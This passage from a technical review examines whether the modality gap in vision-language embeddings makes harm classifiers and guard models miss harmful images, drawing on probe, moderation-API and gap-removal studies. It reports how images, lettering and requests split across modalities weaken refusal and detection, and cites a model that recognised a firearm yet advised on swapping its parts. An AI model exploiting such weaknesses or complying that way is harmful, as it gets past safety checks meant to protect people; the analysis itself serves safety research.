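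Another test, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, supports the same conclusion. A linear classifier trained on short phrases naming the 1,000 classes was right 99.7% of the time on such phrases but only 49.5% of the time on photographs. Centring raised accuracy on photographs by only one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues blame the phrases, which they say were too uniform to teach the classifier good boundaries.

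These results are a serious problem for anyone who infers missed harm from the existence of a gap alone. But the tests used everyday objects, so it isn't known whether harm classifiers meet the conditions. *TextME* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the gap and differences in content for encoders of six modalities, again without harmful material. The average cosine was 0.00 for all of them, but the standard deviation was 0.06 for video, 0.11 for images and 0.15 for audio. The paper's own models, trained only on text, lost more performance where this spread was larger. The correlation was −0.67 across 33 results, but those came from only six encoders, so it is weaker evidence than 33 independent results would be.

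An average of zero is not enough for a harm probe if the remaining variation along g is related to harm. A second invented example shows that even a weak relation can matter. Suppose the text embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.04 along g, about what Zhang and colleagues' figure for CLIP suggests, and harmful texts lie, on average, 0.3 standard deviations further from the images than harmless ones. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, weights each independent direction by the difference between the two groups' means divided by the variance. In the units of the first example, the weight along g is about −1.9, and multiplying it by a gap of 0.82 gives a w · g of about −1.5.

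That shift would cut image recall from 97.7% to about 69%, but a probe that ignored the direction of the gap would lose only 0.03 percentage points of recall on text. A strong penalty on large weights would remove most of the problem, since it shrinks the weights most in directions where the data vary little. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is therefore reassuring about a well-regularised probe on a space where harm is unrelated to the direction of the gap. A developer would have to measure w · g to know whether this applies to a given probe.

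### Text-trained probes on requests with images

The closest measurements on harmful content come from inside multimodal language models. A fixed shift in a guard model's internal activations could have the same effect as the modality gap, even though the guard model doesn't apply w to CLIP's embeddings. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) reports that adding one direction, estimated from other examples, to a vision-language model's activations can change its verdict on whether an input is safe.

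In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025), Zou, Kang and colleagues looked for such a shift in two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They collected safe and unsafe requests that came with a related image, then made a text-only version of each by replacing the image with a caption. For every layer, they trained a linear probe on the text-only versions to separate safe from unsafe requests. In the middle layers, the probes were right about 90% of the time on new text-only requests, but only about 60% of the time on the versions with images. On those versions, the probes detected about 30% of the unsafe requests and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones.

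The gap view predicts errors in this direction, but a constant shift can't account for all of them. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the errors on text were evenly split, these figures imply that scores fell by about 1.8 standard deviations for harmful requests and about 0.4 for harmless ones. Even with the best threshold for image inputs, accuracy would then be only about 71%. Zou and colleagues also trained new probes on the versions with images, and these reached about 65%. So most of the loss came from harmful and harmless requests becoming harder to tell apart.

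*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) also finds that the shift differs between harmful and harmless inputs. Adding an image moved successful jailbreaks far along the direction from refused requests to successful jailbreaks, but barely moved benign requests along it. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that the drift caused by other modalities makes it harder to separate inputs a model should refuse from those it should answer, and that reducing the drift partly restores the separation.

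These findings are consistent with a version of the gap view in which changing modality moves harmful content towards the harmless side and brings the two groups closer together. But this differs from the claim about w · g, and a new threshold would fix much less of the problem.

Zou and colleagues also tried to link the shift to behaviour by comparing the direction in which images moved the activations with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for requests that got a harmful answer and below 0.2 for those that didn't. Even blank images moved the activations somewhat towards the safe side, which suggests that an image's presence matters apart from its content. But the cosine comparison covers only four sets of requests, and the researchers had sorted two of those by whether the attack worked.

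Their tests of the models' answers fit a general shift towards "safe" rather poorly. With generated pictures that illustrated a harmful request, the rate of harmful answers was three to five points lower than with text alone in three of the five models, the same in one and less than three points higher in the other. Pictures that contained the harmful words as lettering raised the rate by at least 19 points in all five. Ford and colleagues' results for more recent chatbots support the same conclusion. Most of the images in that study were harmless additions to harmful text, and attacks succeeded 31% of the time with an image and 35% without one.

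A caption may also name a weapon that the original request only showed, which makes the harm more explicit as well as changing the modality. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) separates these effects by keeping the unsafe image and intent fixed and changing only the prompt's wording. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, explicitly harmful wording moved the activations far towards refusal, although the measured meaning hardly changed. Some of the shift that Zou and colleagues attribute to images may therefore come from explicit words in the captions.

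A test that used the same words in every modality found a much smaller shift. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Omni-UBench, rendered 520 harmful instructions and 500 harmless requests as black text on white images and videos and as synthetic speech. For each modality, they computed a refusal vector by subtracting Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average activation for harmless requests from its average activation for harmful ones. The text refusal vector had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the image vector, 0.97 with the audio vector and 0.90 with the video vector, and the vectors had similar lengths.

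On a scale where harmless text averages 0 and harmful text averages 1, the harmful images, recordings and videos all stayed above 0.9 in the later layers. In the first invented example, the distance between harmful and harmless text is 4, so a drop of 0.1 on this scale would correspond to a w · g of −0.4 and a recall of about 94.5%, which is a modest loss. But clear lettering and speech are easy to transcribe, and a photograph of a threatening gesture might shift much further.

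The results differed when Wang, Li and colleagues split a request between typed text and another modality, for example by asking how to make "the thing in the image" and showing the word "bomb". The refusal vectors for these combinations were only 45–72% as long as the one for text and pointed in somewhat different directions. As a result, harmful and harmless requests were only 33–62% as far apart along the text direction as they were for text. This is again a loss of separation, and it arises when the model has to combine parts that are harmless or vague on their own.

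### Reducing the gap during training

A better test of whether the gap causes missed harm is to change the gap and see whether safety changes too. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. Their method, ReGap, changes how the projector is trained, which is the layer between a vision-language model's image encoder and its language model. (*Safety Geometry Collapse* uses the same name for an unrelated correction.)

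Their measure of the gap, the Modality Integration Rate, compares image vectors with text vectors in every layer of the language model. For each layer, it calculates a distance that grows when the two groups differ in their means or in how they spread around those means. It then adds up these distances and takes the logarithm of the sum. A model can therefore have a high rate even if its mean gap is small, so the measure isn't a substitute for the length of g, let alone for w · g.

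Yang and colleagues compared this measure with the unsafe rate, the share of harmful prompts that got an answer a judge model rated harmful. The prompts were 750 harmful requests, each paired with a related photograph. Across five models, the correlation was 0.71 when they measured the gap after fine-tuning and 0.78 when they measured it after pretraining, the earlier stage that trains the projector. In a random sample of only five models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.98. The models also differed in their training data and design.

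The intervention is more informative. During pretraining, ReGap adds a second term to the loss, the average squared distance between the image vectors and the text vectors at the language model's input:

total loss = captioning loss + α × average squared distance

A short warm-up sets α so that the second term is about as large as the first. Before this change, the distance between image and text vectors in one version of LLaVA was more than 30 times the distance between text vectors.

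The table shows that model's unsafe rates in per cent. The first two rows use the same harmful prompts with different images. In the other rows, the prompts are harmless and the harmful content is in the images.

| Test | Text only | LLaVA | LLaVA with ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, related photograph | 26.1 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
| Harmful prompt, image optimised as an attack | 26.1 | 59.1 | 48.0 |
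| Harm in a generated picture | 2.6 | 31.4 | 29.8 |
| Harm in lettering | 2.6 | 30.4 | 25.9 |
| FigStep, a set of harmful requests in lettering | 0.5 | 59.0 | 58.8 |
| Average of all seven tests | 12.4 | 50.4 | 44.8 |

ReGap removed 5.6 (about 15%) of the 38 points that separate LLaVA from its text-only language model. The effect was larger in two other models, where the average fell from 39.5 to 30.6 (ShareGPT4V) and from 54.4 to 30.1 (MiniGPT-4). Yang and colleagues could test MiniGPT-4 only on the harmful prompts, because it did not follow instructions on the other sets.

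This is the best evidence that some form of the gap contributes to unsafe behaviour, because the training used no safety data. But it doesn't isolate the effect of an offset, because pulling image vectors towards text can also change what information they carry, and LLaVA's average score on general tasks fell from 49.6 to 48.5. Yang and colleagues counted harmful answers, so their results don't show whether a harm classifier would have caught more harm.

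In LLaVA, ReGap helped most when the harmful request was typed and the image merely accompanied it. It helped little or not at all when the harm was in the image, which is the harder case for an image classifier. ShareGPT4V is a partial exception, because its unsafe rate on FigStep fell from 46.9 to 35.1.

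## The case that training data, category coverage and weak perception cause missed harm

ReGap helped least when the harm was in the picture itself, so the harder cases of image moderation may have other causes. Even without a modality gap, a classifier can miss harmful images because its vendor never extended a category to images, its training labels were wrong, it learned to recognise harm mainly from words, or it overlooks the dangerous part of a picture.

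### Categories that accept only text

OpenAI's current developer guide lists 13 categories of harm for omni-moderation, its free moderation model based on GPT-4o. Six apply to images as well as text: three for self-harm, two for violence and one for sexual content. The other seven apply only to text and cover harassment, hate and advice on committing crimes, a more violent version of each, and sexual content involving minors.

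An image sent without text gets a score of 0 in all seven text-only categories. A harmless image would get the same score, so developers can't tell from the score alone that the image wasn't checked for hate. They have to look at another field in the response, which lists the input types each score covers. A tester who ignored that field would measure zero recall on hateful images at any threshold above 0, and an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half, however well the model understood the images.

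This is enough to produce the pattern in the example of the man who typed, photographed and recorded the same threat. Omni-moderation can score the typed version as threatening harassment. It can't score the photograph in that category, although it might flag the image under violence. It can't take the recording, since OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists audio and video as unsupported.

Image coverage has not changed in two years. In its launch post for the model, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI named the same six image categories and said it was working on more. Its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still lists those six and gives accuracy figures for text only. One exclusion, sexual images of minors, is clearly deliberate, since OpenAI offers approved organisations a separate classifier for them and tells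 developers not to send suspected material to omni-moderation.

Category coverage may also explain why Llama Guard 3 Vision caught hardly any weapon images but did reasonably well on sexual ones in the SingGuard Team's tests.

Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested omni-moderation on images alone. They used a language model to rewrite news captions as harmful scenes and five open image generators to produce the images. Eight people rated 1,500 images, with at least four votes on each. The table gives omni-moderation's results at a threshold of 0.5 and counts even mildly harmful images as harmful.

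| Category | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 68.6% | 93.4% | 0.94 |
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 98.2% | 0.92 |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 93.3% | 0.95 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 5.2% | 0.47 |
| Hate | 4.3% | 3.5% | 0.49 |

Omni-moderation has no image category for stereotypes or hate, so the researchers used its highest score in any category. Recall is very low for both self-harm and hate, but the AUROC figures suggest different failures. The model ranks self-harm images well, so a lower threshold would catch many more of them. It does no better than guessing on hateful images, and changing the threshold would not help. The AUROC of 0.49 for hate may slightly understate the model's performance, because the images labeled "not hateful" include gory and sexual ones, which the model correctly scores highly.

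Adding a category doesn't guarantee detection, though. Amazon Rekognition, the only one of the three moderators in the study with a category for hate, caught 6.8% of the hateful images, although everything it flagged was hateful. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, has no such category but caught 56%, and 22% of the images it flagged were hateful. The labels for hate are also less certain than the others. Agreement between the raters was 0.61 for hate and 0.80 for self-harm, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All eight raters came from the same cultural background.

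### Labels for pairs and labels for pictures

Researchers can't freely collect real harmful images for training, so some datasets use generated ones. The usual method starts from a harmless photograph and its caption. A language model rewrites the caption around a harmful idea, an image generator makes a picture from it, and the new pair is labeled harmful. But a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office.

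In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) labelled captions and images separately in a new dataset, ViSUv2. It contains 195,000 real caption-image pairs, each with a generated counterpart. They used a language model to judge the generated captions and two image classifiers to judge the generated images.

| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | 52.3% |
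| Harmful | Harmless | 30.5% |
| Harmless | Harmful | 8.4% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 8.8% |

Labelling every generated pair harmful would therefore introduce at least one error in 47.7% of the pairs. The label would be wrong for 39.3% of the generated images and 17.2% of the generated captions. This difference alone could make a classifier trained on pair labels worse on images, even with equal numbers of images and texts.

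These errors all mark harmless items as harmful, so their most direct effect would be false alarms. They can also cause misses, because a developer might suppress the false alarms by raising the threshold for images, which would let more harmful images through. Pair labels also mark every generated image as harmful and every real photograph as harmless, so a classifier could learn to detect AI-generated images instead of harm. It would then pass real photographs of violence.

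Separate labels are not perfect either. When people checked 1,000 generated pairs, they agreed with 86% of the text labels and 81% of the image labels.

Poppi and colleagues used the new labels to retrain CLIP. Their version, ShieldCLIP, gives a harmful input roughly the embedding of its harmless counterpart, so that search tools and image generators built on CLIP produce less harmful output. Call the real photograph v and the generated image v′. E is the encoder in training, and E₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The main loss for v′ depends on its label:

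if v′ is harmless: loss = −cos(E(v′), E₀(v′))

if v′ is harmful: loss = −cos(E(v′), E₀(v))

The first keeps the image where CLIP originally put it, and the second moves it towards the real photograph. The same applies to captions, and further contrastive terms handle the pairing of images with captions. If only one half of a pair is harmful, these terms change only that half. If both are harmful, they keep the two matched. A wrong label makes training move an image that should have stayed where it was.

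To isolate the effect of the labels, the team retrained the model on the same data with coarser labels. The table gives the percentage of harmful results. In the search tests, the model searches a pool of safe and harmful items for matches to a harmful query, and only the top match counts. In the generation tests, an image generator uses each version of the model to interpret harmful prompts. ViSU is the team's older dataset, and I2P is an independent set of prompts from the web.

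| Training labels | Text query, ViSUv2 | Text query, ViSU | Image query, ViSUv2 | Image query, ViSU | Generation, ViSUv2 | Generation, I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each modality | 3.5 | 14.4 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Mixed pairs labelled harmful | 11.8 | 20.1 | 28.3 | 31.9 | 1.4 | 6.2 |
| All generated items labelled harmful | 14.1 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 27.9 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

Coarser labels made every result worse. Safe-CLIP, the team's earlier method, treats all generated items as harmful. Switching its training set from ViSU to ViSUv2 cut harmful generations on I2P from 21.8% to 8.1%. In one comparison that used harmful ViSUv2 images to retrieve text, Safe-CLIP returned harmful captions less often than ShieldCLIP (15.2% against 20.8%). But with harmful ViSU images, Safe-CLIP returned them more often (59.9% against 22.6%).

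None of these tests measures a harm classifier. Harm would presumably be harder to detect with a probe on ShieldCLIP's embeddings, since the training moves harmful inputs towards harmless ones. But the ablation shows that wrong labels can damage a model with a shared embedding space. Every version in the table started from the same CLIP weights, so they all started with the same modality gap.

A side result from Giakoumoglou and colleagues concerns missing training data rather than wrong labels. They tested SPAI, a tool that detects AI-generated images and whose original training set contained no explicit images. Its average score was 87.6% on harmless generated images but 79.9% on extremely harmful ones. A version trained further on social media images, some of them explicit, averaged 81.4% on the harmless images and 97.3% on the extremely harmful ones. SPAI processes only images, so a gap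 between modalities can't explain the original version's lower score on harmful images. However, all the test images were AI-generated, so the second version may have learned to call explicit images fake.

### Reliance on explicit words

A model trained on well-labelled data with full category coverage can still recognise danger mainly from dangerous words. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, explicit wording moved two chatbots towards refusal while the measured meaning hardly changed. The researchers paired each of 300 generated pictures from a safety benchmark with two questions, one that named the harmful activity and one that referred only to the activity in the image. They measured refusal and meaning along two separate axes of the models' activations.

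Both questions came with the same image, so the mere presence of an image can't explain the difference in refusal. A modality gap could still contribute, because once the harmful words are gone, the information about harm has to come from the image vectors, and a gap could weaken its effect on the verdict.

In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm, but only 53.3% were safe when the image did. The researchers also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37% of them the model seemed to ignore the dangerous detail, and in the other 63% it responded to the detail but raised no concern. For example, when a user asked about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", the model identified the item as a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts.

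The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. In requests the models refused, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on the text. In failed requests with an unsafe image, the harmful parts of the image received 3.0% of the attention on the image. These figures are hard to compare because an image usually has many more parts than a question has words, and the researchers selected the two groups by outcome.

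An intervention gives stronger evidence. The team took the average difference between activations for harmful text that a model refused and activations for image requests that it wrongly answered. They tuned this vector to affect responses to harmless questions as little as possible, then added it to the model's activations without changing its weights. On SIUO, a set in which the text and image are harmful only in combination, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Its rate of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so it was not simply refusing everything. In many of the cases that improved, the model probably already had the information it needed but did not use it to decide whether to refuse.

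All of this concerns chatbots, and a guard model trained differently may depend less on explicit words. OmniGuard-7B's lower recall on requests that combined an image with typed text could have the same explanation, but more than the wording differed in that comparison.

### Overlooking the dangerous object

Weak perception is easiest to see when the text doesn't indicate whether a request is harmful. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to make the item in an image. Some images showed harmless objects such as chairs, and others showed firearms or explosives. The question was always the same, so the model needed the image to decide whether to refuse, but it gave little attention to the objects.

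To measure how well the activations separated the two groups, the researchers used the Fisher discriminant ratio:

F = (μ_safe − μ_unsafe)ᵀ (Σ_safe + Σ_unsafe)⁻¹ (μ_safe − μ_unsafe)

Here μ is a group's average activation and Σ is its covariance, which describes how the group spreads around that average. In one dimension, F is the squared distance between the two averages divided by the sum of the two variances. A constant offset moves both groups equally, so it cancels out and can't lower F.

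F was low across the model's layers. Adding an instruction to refuse unsafe requests improved neither F nor the model's attention to the objects. Adding a short description of the image raised both, and adding the description and the instruction together raised F further. When Park and colleagues removed the image and kept the description, F fell, so the image contributed something that the description did not.

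They also scored how closely the start of each answer resembled a typical refusal. With the plain question, scores for both dangerous and harmless objects clustered near 0. The safety instruction raised both sets of scores together, which works like lowering a threshold, so the model refuses more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Adding the description as well raised scores for dangerous objects much more than for harmless ones.

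This links low attention to poor separation but doesn't prove that one causes the other. LLaVA-1.5-7B is also an old model. It wrote the descriptions itself, so it could often extract useful information about an object when asked to describe it, even if it made little use of that information when answering the original question. Because a description puts visual information into words, reliance on text, or even a modality gap, could also explain the improvement.

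Some failures may occur simply because the classifier can't read the text in an image. Giakoumoglou and colleagues point out that generated images often contain misspelled, distorted or oddly angled lettering, which may stop a moderator from recognising a hateful slogan. They give examples but do not measure how often this happens.

### Telling a shifted score from weak separation

The gap view and the weak-perception view can predict the same recall. In the earlier invented example, a shift of w · g = −1.5 reduced recall from 97.7% to 69.1%. With the same spread and threshold, poor perception could reduce recall by the same amount by moving the two groups' average scores from +2 and −2 to +0.5 and −0.5. The table compares these cases with a third in which the groups move closer together and also shift down by 0.5.

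| | Harmful images | Harmless images | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC | False-positive rate at 97.7% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted score | +0.5 | −3.5 | 69.1% | 0.02% | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| Weak separation | +0.5 | −0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 76% | 84% |
| Both | +0.5 | −1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 92% | 50% |

A test with only harmful images would give the same result in all three cases, so harmless images are needed to distinguish them. A lower threshold for images can restore recall without many false alarms only in the first case.

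A tester with matched content can check this by plotting the scores of harmful and harmless items in each modality. Two numbers summarise the plot: the midpoint between the two averages, and the distance between them in standard deviations. A constant offset moves the midpoint and leaves the distance alone. Poor perception shrinks the distance. For a guard that outputs only labels, the tester can estimate the distance from one pair of rates, assuming bell curves of equal width:

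distance = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The weak-separation row gives 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and the shifted row gives 0.5 − (−3.5) = 4.

Both patterns appear in Giakoumoglou and colleagues' results for self-harm. Their percentages imply that omni-moderation flagged 14 of 94 self-harm images, with one false alarm. Rekognition flagged 61 but also about a fifth of the other images, and its AUROC was only 0.71. If omni-moderation's scores follow bell curves of equal width, it could match Rekognition's recall with a false-positive rate of about 3%. Most of omni-moderation's misses therefore come from a high threshold, while Rekognition has trouble telling self-harm from other content.

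However, omni-moderation's low scores are not evidence of a modality gap. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.5 and counted mild cases as harmful, though OpenAI's policy may not. OpenAI also calibrates the scores as probabilities, which tend to be low for kinds of harm that are rare in the calibration data. Determining whether the change of modality lowered the scores would require comparing them with scores for the same content in text form.

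Weak separation doesn't prove poor perception either, because a gap that varies with content could also cause it. In the earlier example where only the harmful images shifted, by −3, AUROC also fell to 76%. Score distributions can rule out a constant offset as the whole explanation, but finding out why the groups moved closer together takes a further experiment, such as changing the labels or adding a description.

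A shifted score and weak separation can also occur together, as seems to have happened when Zou and colleagues tested their text-trained probes on requests with images.

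## Whether removing the gap restores detection

If the modality gap causes a classifier's misses, removing only the gap should reduce them. Removing it should change little if the misses come from wrong labels, unsupported categories or weak perception. Yang and colleagues' ReGap training does not test this cleanly, because it may also have changed what information the image vectors carried. Altering a frozen model's embeddings with a fixed formula is a cleaner test.

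### Four operations called gap removal

"Removing the gap" can mean at least four calculations. Let v be the unit vector in the direction of the gap and z an item's embedding, so that z · v is the item's position along the gap. Let μ be the mean embedding for the item's modality and m the modality's average position along the gap.

| Operation | New embedding | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
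| Subtract a fixed offset | z − m v | −2.06 |
| Delete the gap direction | z − (z · v) v | −2.13 |
| Delete it and renormalise | the same, scaled back to length 1 | −9.14 |
| Full centring | z − μ, scaled back to length 1 | +2.47 |

The first operation moves all the images by the same amount, so they keep their differences along v. The second also removes those differences. The third then stretches what is left of each embedding, and stretches it more the further the item lay along v. Full centring subtracts the whole mean, including any part at right angles to v.

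The accuracy figures come from Sharma and Saxena, who tested two CLIP encoders and one SigLIP encoder (a similar model from Google) on five datasets of ordinary images, such as animals, satellite photographs and house numbers. The classifier was zero-shot, meaning it had no training on the classes. It compared each image with a text prompt for each class and chose the class with the most similar prompt.

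A single direction accounts for nearly all of the distance between the image and text means, so it makes sense to speak of one gap direction here. Sharma and Saxena checked this in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset by finding the direction on half of the data and testing it on the other half. On average, random directions separated images from text no better than chance.

Subtracting the fixed offset changed 27% of all predictions, which the averages in the table don't show. It turned 7.8% of all predictions from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right, and the remaining changes were from one wrong class to another. Rescaling an image embedding can't change which prompt it matches best, so the extra loss from renormalising must come from rescaling the prompt embeddings. Prompts that lay far along v get a boost unrelated to the image.

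### The prompts "safe" and "harmful"

A developer could build a zero-shot harm classifier in the same way, with one prompt for "harmful" and one for "safe". Call their embeddings t_h and t_s. The classifier flags an image x if it is more similar to t_h, so its score is

s = x · t_h − x · t_s = x · (t_h − t_s)

This is a linear probe with weights w = t_h − t_s and a threshold of 0. Subtracting a fixed vector c from every image gives

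(x − c) · (t_h − t_s) = s − c · (t_h − t_s)

The last term is the same for every image. Sharma and Saxena show that, for any number of classes, the offset lowers each class's score by c · t_class, which adds a bias for or against that class. These biases can change the winning class in complicated ways when there are 1,000 classes, but with two classes they are exactly equivalent to changing the threshold, as with the shifted probe scores in the earlier examples.

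The bias can still be large. Suppose the gap is 0.82 long and the "harmful" prompt lies 0.02 further from the images along v than the "safe" prompt does. CLIP's text embeddings seem to have a standard deviation of about 0.04 along v, so wording alone could produce a difference of 0.02. The gap then lowers every image's score by 0.82 × 0.02, or about 0.016. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, that divides the odds of "harmful" by about 5, so a 50% probability of harm becomes 16%. Subtracting the gap vector would correct this kind of miss. But if the "harmful" prompt lies closer to the images than the "safe" prompt does, the gap makes flagging more likely, and subtracting it would create misses.

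Full centring sets the average image's score to zero, so if the scores are roughly symmetric, this classifier flags about half of all images, however many are harmful. That is about the right share on a benchmark with equally common classes, which may explain part of the 2.47-point gain. A moderation service receives mostly harmless images, so it would have to choose a new threshold after centring.

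A rise in recall after gap removal supports the gap view only if the test also shows that the classifier did not simply become more likely to flag inputs in general, whether harmful or not.

### Predictions that pile onto a few classes

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show how far such a bias can go. They took a CLIP model and ten datasets of ordinary images, and moved the image and text embeddings towards each other:

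x becomes x − αg, and t becomes t + αg

In this formula the two means are equal at α = 0.5. The gap shrank steadily as α increased, but average accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The explanation is the same class bias. Ignoring the final rescaling to length 1, the correction changes the classes' relative scores for an image only through the term −α(g · t_class). Sato and colleagues ranked the classes by −g · t_class and compared this ranking with the results at α = 0.5. Averaged over the ten datasets, the rank correlation was 0.74 with the number of images assigned to a class, 0.80 with the increase in that number, and 0.78 with the number of previously correct images that were wrongly reassigned to the class. All 30 correlations were positive. The researchers call the classes that are assigned too many images prediction hubs.

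When one of only two classes becomes a prediction hub, the classifier flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. If "harmful" became the hub, recall would rise sharply, but a test set without harmless images could not reveal the false positives.

Two methods that reduce the gap through training, CLIPRefine and AlignCLIP, maintained or raised accuracy in the same study. But training changes more than the distance between the means, so these results don't show that the smaller gap was the cause. With CLIPRefine, too, accuracy tended to be lower when predictions were more concentrated, but the relation was weaker.

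Deleting the gap direction may also remove useful information. In *TowerBridge*, Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) looked for directions in which images resemble wrong captions more than their own. The two strongest were closely aligned with the gap and with the mean that images and texts share. Removing these two directions worsened image-caption matching on every CLIP model they tested, while shrinking them by 10% improved it on every model. Alomari and colleagues conclude that the directions contain useful content. If so, deletion could fail to restore detection even where a fixed offset had caused the misses, so that failure should not count against the gap view.

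### Where closing the gap helps

Other studies from 2026 report clear benefits, but mostly on tasks that work differently from harm classification. Chowers and colleagues found that closing the gap makes zero-shot classification more robust, in that adding noise to the prompts' embeddings is less likely to change an image's class. Their method first removes any part of the gap vector that would favour one prompt over another, then moves all the prompts' embeddings towards those of the images.

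Chowers and colleagues prove that, without noise, this shift leaves each image's nearest prompt unchanged, and accuracy in their experiments stayed the same. With the prompts "safe" and "harmful", the shifted classifier would therefore miss the same images as before, but its decisions would change less when the prompts were reworded. That consistency is useful because switching caption templates can lower these models' accuracy by more than 6%. The researchers also tested reworded text on multiple-choice questions about images, where closing the gap improved accuracy considerably.

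The gap matters more when a task depends on distances between items of different modalities. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues, 2026) covers one such task, clustering, which groups items by meaning. If the gap vector g is at right angles to all differences in meaning, each image and text lies ‖g‖/2 from the joint centre of its category along the gap. This adds ‖g‖²/4 to the average squared distance from the centre, so every category spreads out and overlaps more with the others. But when a program ranks only captions for a given image, the gap adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the ranking doesn't change.

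Grassucci and colleagues tested this on MSR-VTT, a set of captioned video clips, by shifting a trained model's embeddings until the gap was zero. Clustering quality rose by 17.5 points on a 100-point scale, and search results hardly changed. They also trained models with a new loss that closes the gap. On the photographs and captions of MSCOCO, this loss cut the gap from 0.47 to 0.03 and raised clustering quality from 13.0 to 23.6, but the share of searches with the right top result fell from 74.6% to 70.3%. A third model, trained at a fixed temperature, had a gap of only 0.12 but scored 13.0 on clustering, the same as the model with the 0.47 gap. The size of the gap alone therefore does not explain these results.

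Sharma and Saxena found an even larger effect when images and texts shared one search index. Search quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0002 before any correction, because items of the query's own modality filled the top places. Deleting the gap direction raised it to 0.216, while deleting random directions left it at 0.0002. A moderation system that compares each new image with a stored bank of harmful texts and images could have the same problem. The new image's nearest neighbours would nearly all be images, so the harmful texts would have little effect on the result. Of the designs discussed so far, this one seems the most likely to benefit from gap removal.

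Matching the two means may not remove the gap. In 21 of Sharma and Saxena's 23 combinations, the image and text distributions still differed after full centring. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues tried a finer method in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (2026). They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and deleted the features that respond only to images or only to text.

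Deleting the features specific to one modality merged the image and text distributions, while only shifting their means left them apart and degraded performance. Dhimoïla and colleagues say that the deletion did not harm search. That fits five of their six models, for which their measure of lost recall was at most 0.021, but it was 0.125 for the smaller CLIP model. Many of the deleted features they inspected reflected trivia such as badly cropped pictures. Whether some image-only features also carry signs of harm is an open question. If a threatening gesture has no counterpart in captions, this method would delete the feature a harm classifier needs to detect it.

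### Centring and refusals

All the results so far concern ordinary content. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) worked with images labelled safe or unsafe. They wanted to make chatbots refuse the unsafe ones by using a refusal direction learned from text. For each layer, they averaged the model's activations for harmful text instructions that it refused, and subtracted the average for harmless ones that it answered. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction d for that layer.

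At first the direction d did not work properly on images. In Gemma3-4B, both safe and unsafe images lay far towards refusal, and pushing the activations along d at one layer made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe images. D'Incà and colleagues suspected that any image shifts the activations this way. To estimate the shift, they averaged the model's activations for images of random colours, which have no meaning, and subtracted this average from every image's activation. Unsafe images then moved towards the refused texts and safe images towards the answered ones. The measured separation also rose in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL-3.5-8B.

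The raw activations already contain the distinction that centring makes easier to see with cosine similarity. If h is an image's activation, d the direction used to score it, and μ the average activation for the coloured images, centring changes the score from h · d to h · d − μ · d. Every score shifts by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. D'Incà and colleagues measured separation with cosine similarity, which also divides by the activation's length. When all images share a large common component, that length is large and the cosines lie close together, and centring spreads them out. A linear probe on the raw activations could have made the same distinction with a different threshold. The result is therefore evidence for a real offset between modalities, of the kind that a separate threshold can fix.

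The team then built a full method, MARS, which pushes an activation along d only if its centred score is positive. They compared it with a version without centring by having models caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images from ViSU. The table gives the percentage of images that each model refused to caption, with safe images first.

| Model | Unmodified | MARS without centring | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
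| Gemma3-4B | 0.0 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |

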